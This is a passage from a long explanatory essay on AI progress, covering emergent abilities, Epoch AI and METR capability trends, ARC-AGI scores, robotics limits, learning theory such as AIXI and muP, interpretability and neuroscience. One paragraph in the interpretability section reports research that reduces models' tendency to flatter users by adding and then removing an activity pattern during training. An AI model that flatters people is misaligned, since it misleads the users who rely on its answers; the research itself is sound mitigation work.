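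So the chance of learning a skill can rise gradually with model size, even though each model either learns it or doesn't. But the low-scoring copies had failed to answer in multiple-choice form at all, so this jump reflects learning how to take the test more than knowledge of the subjects.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside small models for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. One of their tasks was to continue a sequence that had begun to repeat itself. They compared ten copies of each model, and the copies learned the task abruptly, at different points in training. Some copies of the smaller models never learned it. The jump came when parts of the network learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the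 jump, that version could do most of what the later one could.

These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A model's loss averages over an enormous number of skills, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns many of them suddenly. But the last two experiments used small models, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to measure how much its abilities depend on chance. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book updated in October 2026, still treats the sudden appearance of abilities as contested.

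A smooth rise on a carefully chosen measure is also less useful to a forecaster than it sounds, because all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits correct is useless, so in practice an ability may well arrive suddenly.

### The long trends

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 tests, so it doesn't depend on any single one. A model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests, and a test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, so a statistical model has to estimate the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulty together. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150.

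Epoch AI estimates that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. In a later analysis, it found a nearly straight-line rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. At the start of August 2026, the highest score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The earlier rate is an average of uneven gains. In one set of figures from Epoch AI, the record rose by 7 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then by less than 1 point in the next eleven months. Some of this difference may be noise, since the estimate for GPT-4 could be off by several points in either direction.

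The index's units are also partly a matter of choice. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. So a straight line on this index could be a curve on another reasonable scale. Schaeffer's point about scoring applies here to the whole field.

Public models may also be a poor guide to the models laboratories have internally. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the research organisation METR investigated Anthropic, including its unreleased models. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Globaia adds that the benchmark trend uses Anthropic's own version of the index, and that METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement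 more than would be ideal. The near-constant rate since 2024 is therefore well supported only for models that outsiders can test.

METR is better known for its time horizons. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the series in round numbers:

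| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model, and it is running out of them. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in a progress report for February it said the larger set was nearly saturated too. In the spring METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 or 17 hours, and it regards anything above 16 as unreliable. The chart therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

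Time horizons may have grown so fast partly because a long task, like the ten-token answer, succeeds only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing one of 693 steps. The horizon therefore grows tenfold while the success rate on each step rises by less than one percentage point.

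This simple picture also doesn't match the results for Claude Opus 4.5. If errors were spread evenly over the work, a model's horizon for 80% success would be about a third of its horizon for 50%. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that it was 27 minutes. The model seems to have failed at some fairly short tasks while succeeding at much longer ones, which suggests that length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard for it.

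### Whether 2024 was a breakthrough

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, around the time the trends became steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how closely the steeper trends are connected to reasoning models. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The series were the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

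On the first three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is good evidence of a breakthrough, if a breakthrough means a jump in a measured trend. It isn't conclusive, because several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and have no outside tools, and laboratories haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The other three series focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. So the jump may have been large where laboratories could use automatic checks in training and small elsewhere. But Epoch AI had only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so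 it could have missed an acceleration.

The dates give some support to a more gradual acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the index accelerated in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, while METR's horizons accelerated in October. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method looks for a single breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more continuous. At about the same time, laboratories were also spending more on reinforcement learning and letting models write for longer, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects.

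Even a clear jump wouldn't prove that the new method was necessary. In December 2024 o1 scored 142.7 on the index, and the best model without reasoning scored 135.2. Models without reasoning were improving by 6 points a year. At that rate they would have matched o1's score in about 15 months. We can't tell whether they would have, because Epoch AI's list of record-setting models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

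### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the best test case for this dispute because Chollet designed it to expose larger models' inability to learn something new from very little experience. It has had three versions.

In a typical puzzle from the first version (2019), the example grids show green outlines on a black background. In the answers, every area that an outline completely encloses is yellow.

The second version (2025) uses the same format but makes the rules harder to combine. In one puzzle, small shapes at the edge of the grid each have a different colour and number of holes. The solver has to work out, without being told, that these shapes are a key, then count the holes in the larger shapes elsewhere and colour each one to match.

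The third version (2026) consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the goal is. In one game, the player has to discover by trying that pressing the right squares can rotate some coloured bars and make them longer or shorter. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

For the human comparison, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and that people could solve every game. The table gives leading or well-known results.

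| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | About 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76%, or 88% with far more compute |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Spring 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
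| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapter harness | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

Both Astra results come from the same model. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the record when it gets too long. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none, so its main difficulty under the standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out.

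Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests. In July, OpenAI had found that retaining reasoning and condensing the record also roughly tripled Sol's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*). The fairer comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

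With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even when they won. It noticed that frontier models now tend either to understand a game and play it efficiently or not to understand it at all. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

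Supporters of scaling can say that their methods were enough to pass the test, since language models passed it without the separate program search that Chollet had recommended or a special component for objects or geometry. The laboratories that failed the first version in 2024 later passed it by training on more problems and using more compute.

On the other reading, scaling failed and laboratories had to change their method. ARC scores rose only from zero to about 5% between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, despite an enormous difference in training. When o3 passed the first version of ARC, Chollet wrote that no amount of extra compute would have let GPT-4 do the same, and that further progress depended on new ideas. Astra's behaviour also looks a lot like what he had asked for. It invented a compact notation for the rules of each game, and when ARC Prize tested it in a setup that let it run code, it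 wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted the patrols' movements.

The second reading is right about the models of 2024, because the older approach had plainly stalled on ARC-AGI. But that doesn't mean closing the next gap will also require a new idea. Scores on the third version rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, and because the laboratories keep their methods secret, nobody outside them knows whether this required an idea as new as reasoning models were. ARC-AGI is therefore much better evidence of what models can do than of how developers achieved those results.

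Each new version of ARC has also been beaten sooner. The first lasted five years before a model reached 85%, the second lasted eleven months, and the adapter result on the third came within six months. Better general ability probably explains some of that speedup, but some may come from training on similar puzzles, which companies have good reason to do now that they advertise their ARC scores.

### What high scores leave out

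Test designers need tasks they can state clearly and mark automatically. As Lee points out, a lot of work isn't like this. It depends on other people, its goals change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, so models should improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), argues that this makes the best-known forecasts far too optimistic. He uses data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work, which suggest much shorter time horizons than METR's chart does. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a success rate of about 50% on METR's 12-hour tasks.

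Naam is probably right that METR's figures overstate how much real work a model can do alone. But it is less clear why the gap is growing. As agents improve, employees may give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on passing or failing. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. METR applied this measure to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, and that only two of them made real progress. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, but it shows that an agent can finish hours-long tasks and still add little to something experts have already improved dozens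 of times.

Another problem is contamination, where a model may have memorised a test's questions and answers because they are on the web. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this by writing about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some families of models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, but the strongest models did about equally well on both. So contamination had inflated some scores, but it couldn't explain most of the progress of the best models on that test. ARC Prize keeps some of its games unpublished so that models can't memorise them, but models can still practise on similar ones.

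An average can also hide very uneven abilities. Astra scored much lower on office work than on the games. It got 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one of automating whole workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Its gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were even more uneven. AI Central's *Convergent Evolution* reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, up from Sol's 80.5%, and 57.9% on a programming test, up from 37.3%. On a broad index of general ability, the two models were almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9.

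### Skills that need a body

All these tests run on computers, and sceptics point out that progress has been slower with physical skills, such as picking up a box, which most children can do years before they can do algebra. In 2025, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, while V-JEPA 2's robot arm still failed to grasp a box in three out of four attempts.

Driverless cars show how long it can take to get from a first success to a dependable product. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA held a race across the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle got a little over seven miles along a 142-mile course. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, which was a large jump if measured by the number of finishers. But Waymo didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix. Winning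 the race took only one good run, far fewer than the millions a taxi company needs in traffic.

The gap may have several causes. Robots have no training data comparable in quantity to the text on the web, because hardly anyone has recorded the forces and movements of ordinary work. They also have to practise in real time, and they break things. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that video is the wrong data to train on, because people rely heavily on touch when they use their hands.

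If the problem is mainly a shortage of data, laboratories could solve it by steady work. There were some signs of this in 2025, when the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. The robot was slow and made mistakes, but it used much the same kind of network as a language model. If Brooks is right about touch, companies will need new sensors and a good deal of new research as well. Either way, slow progress in robotics matters more if AGI is defined to cover most paid work than if it is defined to cover only cognitive tasks.

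Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, argues more broadly that long trends can end, using steam power as his example. Steam engines started pumping water out of mines in 1712. Over fifty years later, a more efficient design allowed them to power factories, and then came trains, ocean-going ships and, from 1884, turbines that generate electricity. By 1890, steam had been successful for nearly two centuries. But it then lost the competition to power cars, and it was never suitable for aeroplanes. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may reach similar limits, but says nobody knows when.

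We can't use an argument that applies to every technology to predict whether this one will reach its limits before or after AGI. Brooks also warns that things don't work until they do, which should make sceptics about robots as cautious as enthusiasts for language models. But his steam example is useful because steam's limits appeared in new uses while its performance in old ones kept improving. Engineers kept making steam power stations more efficient for decades after 1900, and a chart of their progress would not have shown that aircraft needed a different engine.

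## Whether theory has begun to guide engineering

A theory can sometimes show where a method's limits lie, which a chart of past performance can't. In 1824 Sadi Carnot described an ideal heat engine and proved that no engine working between the same two temperatures could be more efficient. His theory also explained why real engines wasted so much heat. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel designed his engine by trying to get closer to Carnot's ideal.

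A theory can define an ideal, explain existing results, or help engineers decide what to build. AI has plenty of theory of the first two kinds but much less of the third.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at the largest machine-learning conference for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real progress with metals, dyes and glass, but said that chemists later had to throw out most of the alchemists' theories.

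One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular way to speed up training by rescaling the numbers inside a network. Its inventors thought it worked because it stopped the inputs to each layer from drifting as earlier layers changed. Rahimi complained that people repeated this explanation without good evidence. The next year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT added noise to make the inputs drift, and the networks still trained about as well, so the usual explanation was probably wrong even though the technique worked.

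Yann LeCun called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering nearly always comes before theory, as it did with telescopes, steam engines and aeroplanes. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade because they couldn't prove that training would succeed.

LeCun's history leaves out cases where theory came first. James Clerk Maxwell predicted radio waves more than 20 years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and nobody would have built a nuclear reactor by tinkering. If AGI is more like a reactor than a steam engine, the lack of theory is a serious problem. But LeCun was right about the years that followed, when language models improved enormously with little help from theory.

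Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are among the most optimistic theorists. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a theory of how networks learn is now forming, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics" because they expect it to resemble physics. Yet they write that theory has little effect on daily practice and that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". They accept Rahimi's description of the field but, like LeCun, use steam engines and aeroplanes to argue that a theory can still come later.

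### An ideal agent that nobody can build

The most ambitious theory of general intelligence starts with prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict the next item in any sequence:

1. Find every computer program whose output begins with the sequence so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each possible next item, add up the weights of the programs that predict it. The item with the largest total is the most probable.

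*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, uses the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Most people would expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58. If the program for this formula is 40 bits longer than the one for "2k", Solomonoff's method gives it about a trillionth of the weight and so predicts 10. If the next number were 58, the method would discard the shorter program.

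Hutter's AIXI extends this from predicting to acting. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It calculates the reward each plan would bring in each environment and takes the action with the highest weighted average. AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for exploring because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, an action that reveals which environment AIXI is in will score well if the information leads to more reward later.

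Legg and Hutter used the same weights to measure the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

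Suppose there are only two environments, both adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. In the alternation game, the agent earns 2^−k in round *k* if its action differs from its previous one. In the slide game, resting at the bottom of a slide earns 2^−(k+4). Climbing earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and earns 2^−k. Assume the shortest program for the alternation game takes 3 bits and the shortest for the slide game takes 6 (real ones would be longer). One agent alternates perfectly but is too short-sighted to climb. The other plans ahead and does as well as possible in both games.

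| | Weight | Short-sighted agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in alternation game | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward in slide game | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Υ | – | 0.063 | 0.068 |

The short-sighted agent scores only 6% lower than the planner, because the slide game counts for so little. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a different language made the slide game 3 bits long and the alternation game 6 bits long, the short-sighted agent would score less than a third as much as the planner.

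Legg and Hutter point out that changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program, and they expect this number to be small. However, each weight depends exponentially on the number of bits, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight about 1,000-fold. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of language may matter in practice.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simple environments altogether. Legg and Hutter had defended this preference as part of what people mean by intelligence. In their example, a man repeatedly offers you a $10 note and gives it to you if you say "yes". Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the thirteenth. Saying "yes" again is still the intelligent choice, even though someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might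 survive. The example is a good reason to prefer simple explanations, but it doesn't show that each extra bit in an environment's description should halve its weight.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because it depends on K. To find K, someone would have to check every shorter program, and some of these run forever. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop, so a researcher who has found a short program can't always rule out a shorter one. AIXI also depends on K, and it would have to consider every possible future as well.

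Researchers can still approximate both the universal intelligence measure, Υ, and AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned Υ into a practical test by running agents in environments made from randomly sampled programs. Veness, Hutter and others built a simplified AIXI that learned small games, including a version of Pac-Man. The theory was popular in the AGI conference community, and Hutter taught a tutorial on it at the 2013 conference, according to Kühnberger and colleagues. But nobody has scaled these programs up into a competitor to language models.

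### Prediction and compression

The theory connects more closely with language models through data compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. Reducing a model's loss is the same as making it a better compressor, and Solomonoff's method amounts to looking for the shortest description of the data.

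In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether language models could compress data other than text. Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43% of their original size and recorded speech to 16%. PNG, a standard image format, compressed the same patches to 58%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30%. So the model had learned something about patterns in general, or could at least pick up new ones from its context. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is needed to unpack the files and takes up far more space than the test data.

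*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and others, pursued Solomonoff's ideal more directly, training networks on the output of randomly generated programs. With enough programs, a large enough network and perfect training, the result would approach Solomonoff's predictor. In the experiments, larger networks predicted better, and some of their skill carried over to other kinds of sequences.

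Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, add more recent results suggesting that a good enough predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They see pretraining as a rough approximation to universal prediction, to which developers can add planning. This somewhat supports the idea that current methods could advance a long way without meeting a fundamental obstacle, although they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

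The theoretical guarantees are weak support for scaling because they apply only in the limit of unlimited compute, where trying every possible program would also work. The disagreement about scaling is over what laboratories can do with the compute they can afford.

Current language models fall short of the AIXI ideal in that their parameters are frozen at release, while AIXI keeps learning for as long as it runs. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI should be compared with the whole procedure for training a model, judged by its performance over a lifetime of learning. By that standard, continual learning is a basic part of general intelligence.

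Universal AI has given engineers little guidance. Genewein and colleagues themselves say it arguably isn't the main driver of modern AI. It may have had more influence on individuals, such as DeepMind co-founder Legg.

### Explaining what engineers already know

Laboratories have used scaling laws to plan training runs since 2020 without knowing why the laws hold. Theorists have since proposed several explanations.

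One explanation for why loss falls slowly as networks grow is that language varies in a great many ways. Suppose a network learns by dividing the possible inputs into small regions and fitting each one separately. If the inputs vary in only one way, it needs twice as many regions to halve their width. If the inputs vary in ten independent ways, it needs 2^10, or about a thousand, times as many.

The other explanation assumes that text requires a huge number of separate skills, and that the *k*th most common one comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−1.1. If a network with room for *n* skills learns the most common ones first, the frequencies of the skills it lacks add up to roughly a constant times n^−0.1, so the total loss would follow a power law.

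Both accounts predict a power law, so observing one doesn't show which is right. A better test would be to calculate the exponent from measurements of the data before training the models. Simon and colleagues say that no theory can reliably do this in realistic settings yet, though they mention recent progress. They add that the exponents may also depend on the network's design and training method.

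A theory that gave the scaling exponent for a new design would let researchers choose between designs before training anything large. It might also predict where the scaling curve will flatten, which fitted formulas predict poorly.

Theorists have had more success with a discovery called the edge of stability. Training is like walking down into a valley, with steps proportional to the slope. If the valley is a parabola with curvature *s* and the learning rate (which sets the size of the steps) is η, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1 and s = 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so the walker overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With s = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and the walker gets further away with every step. The walker gets closer only if s is below 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

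In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that, in the simplest form of training, the curvature rises by itself to about the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays there. Alex Damian and colleagues explained that it stops rising because the network's weights start to bounce from side to side, which pushes them towards flatter regions. Later work predicts the network's path in some detail, and the predictions match experiments closely.

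This is good science, and the measurements came before the theory, as they often did in physics. But nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises in realistic networks. The cleanest results are also for training that uses the whole dataset at every step, which is far too slow for a large language model.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

The best example of theory that engineers can use is maximal update parametrisation, or μP. Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate. They usually do this by trying many, which is impossible for a model they can afford to train only once. Settings that suit a small model can make a large one fail.

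*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, explains why and gives a solution. Each neuron multiplies each signal from the previous layer by a parameter, then adds up the results. If there are *n* signals and the parameters start out random, the results mostly cancel, so the total grows only as √n. But the changes made by training tend to push the total in the same direction, so their combined effect grows as *n*.

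Suppose each signal has size 1, and one training step changes each parameter by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total. In a layer 256 neurons wide, the total rises by 0.256. In a layer 8,192 neurons wide, it rises by 8.2, which could ruin the network. Dividing the wider layer's learning rate by 32, the ratio of the two widths, brings the change back to 0.256.

For a common training method, μP uses exactly this rule in the middle layers. It uses different rules for the first and last layers and for the network's random starting weights. With these rules, the best learning rate for the small model stays close to the best for the large one. In one experiment with ordinary scaling, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between those two widths.

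The theory's main contribution was to show which combination of rules to use, since engineers could have found a rule for the learning rate by trial and error. Some combinations keep training stable, but in very wide networks the internal features hardly change, so the network makes poor use of its layers. μP keeps training stable and lets every layer learn.

*Tensor Programs V* reports two large savings:

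- For BERT-large, a Google language model with 350 million parameters, the researchers tuned the settings on a model with 13 million. They beat the published results, and all the tuning cost about as much as training BERT-large once.
- For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they tuned a model with 40 million. They again beat the published results, and the tuning cost 7% as much as the main training run.

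μP was designed for wider networks, and it works less well for deeper ones. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, fixed this by dividing each block's contribution by the number of layers, along with several related adjustments. Settings tuned on a model with 2 layers then worked on one with 128, which Yang and other colleagues had argued was impossible. At 1.9 billion parameters, the new rules saved 12% of the compute for models of the best shape and 34% for very deep ones, compared with μP.

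The new rules also corrected an older finding. Kaplan and colleagues had found that networks did best when about 100 times as wide as they were deep, and many laboratories copied that ratio. But such comparisons put the deeper networks at a disadvantage by using the wrong settings for them. With the new rules, a ratio of about 10 did almost as well.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) fairly calls μP a "notable achievement" of modern theory, but theory doesn't always beat measurement. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared an extended version of μP with a formula they had fitted to smaller models. By their formula, the best learning rate falls by 14% when the model doubles in size and by 22% when the training data doubles. They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion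 tokens, and those that used the formula did clearly better on exam questions in English and Chinese than those that used μP.

The result doesn't refute the original theory, because Zhou and colleagues had to combine μP with newer rules for depth, longer training and mixture-of-experts designs, any of which could have caused the problem. But laboratories need rules that work for all of these together. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also found that the best settings don't carry over to longer training without adjustment. Simon and colleagues add that the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why μP works so well at ordinary widths.

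All of this helps laboratories scale up existing designs, so it mostly supports incremental progress. It could also help with breakthroughs, because researchers usually try new ideas on small models. *Tensor Programs V* notes that the settings they find there often work badly on larger models, so they might abandon a good idea because of a bad learning rate. That mistake would be less likely if settings transferred reliably between model sizes, although researchers would still have to come up with the idea.

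### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how trained networks function. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and for the steps by which the network combines them. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own work to physics. They consider it largely qualitative so far, because it relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws.

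What researchers see inside networks has begun to affect how people build them. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that language models give a surprising amount of attention to the first token of a text, even when it is meaningless. A standard transformer has to divide 100% of its attention among the tokens, so when a part of the network finds nothing relevant, it learns to put the unneeded attention on the first token. This explained why models broke down when software deleted the start of a long conversation to save memory. Keeping the first four tokens largely solved the problem.

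Designers have since changed the calculation itself. A token with score *s* normally gets a share of attention equal to e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. Three irrelevant tokens with scores of 0 would get 33% each. In gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025, each attention calculation adds a learned term e^b to the sum. If *b* is 3, each of the three tokens gets only 4%, and no token gets the rest.

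Alibaba's Qwen team tested a different solution the same year, a gate that can shut off the result of an attention calculation. In models with up to 15 billion parameters, the gate improved performance and nearly eliminated the excess attention to the first token. Alibaba then used it in Qwen3-Next. Both solutions are useful refinements, but neither is close to a new way of learning.

Researchers working with Anthropic changed the training process instead. In 2025 they identified patterns of activity in two small models that corresponded to traits such as flattery. They then added the pattern for a trait while training the models further on data that encouraged it. Because the added pattern already produced the trait, training didn't have to change the parameters to produce it. When the researchers removed the pattern afterwards, the models flattered people less than they otherwise would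 have. The researchers reported little loss of general ability, but a result in small models doesn't show that the method works in frontier models.

Interpretability may be more useful for settling disputes about what networks learn. The Othello experiment, for example, let researchers check whether a text model represented the board. Larger questions, such as whether a frontier model has a world model good enough for planning, are much harder to settle this way. Researchers still have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature, so they can examine the same network and disagree about what they have found.

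## What neuroscience has given AI research, and what it gets back

Researchers who look inside artificial networks are doing something close to neuroscience, except that they can record and change every number in the network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. AI researchers have often said they take ideas from the brain, the only system known to have general intelligence. The people who thought AGI research was maturing in 2011 pointed to its growing links with neuroscience.

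Claims that neuroscience has contributed to AI vary a lot in strength. A discovery about the brain may have led engineers to build something they wouldn't otherwise have built, or it may have given them only a vague idea and some vocabulary. Sometimes engineers found a method for their own reasons and noticed the resemblance to the brain afterwards.

### The visual cortex and convolution

Convolution is the AI technique that most plausibly came from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells", which fired when the cat saw an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and "complex cells", which also preferred one angle but tolerated changes in position. They suggested that each complex cell combined signals from several simple cells.

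In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron. One layer detects a small pattern at every position, the next responds if the pattern appears anywhere nearby, and later pairs of layers detect combinations of patterns. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest descends from theirs.

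But the engineers borrowed selectively. A convolutional network uses the same parameters at every position, so a filter covering 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25 of them. With separate parameters at each of 10,000 positions, it would need 250,000. Neurons in different parts of the visual cortex can't share their connections like this. The networks also learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter affects the error. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to do this.

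In another feature modelled on the brain, the 2012 network's active units suppressed their neighbours. Two years later, a team building a successor found that this didn't help and left it out. In 2020 Google researchers showed that transformers could match the best convolutional networks at recognising images, given enough training data. So the convolutional structure taken from the cat's brain was very useful for decades, but not indispensable.

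### From animal learning to dopamine

Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology than to neuroscience. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from a reward in proportion to how much it surprises them. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology, and Andrew Barto extended this idea to events that follow one another in time. This led to temporal-difference learning, which Sutton set out in 1988. The learner corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one, without waiting for the final reward.

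In a simple version, the error at step *t* is

δ_t = r_t + V_t − V_(t−1)

Here r_t is the reward at that step, and V_t is the learner's new prediction of the reward still to come. The learner then adds a fraction of the error to its previous prediction.

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1. It can't predict when the light will come on. All its predictions start at zero, and it corrects each one by half the error. The table gives the error at each step.

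| Trial | Light | Tone | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Then one trial without juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

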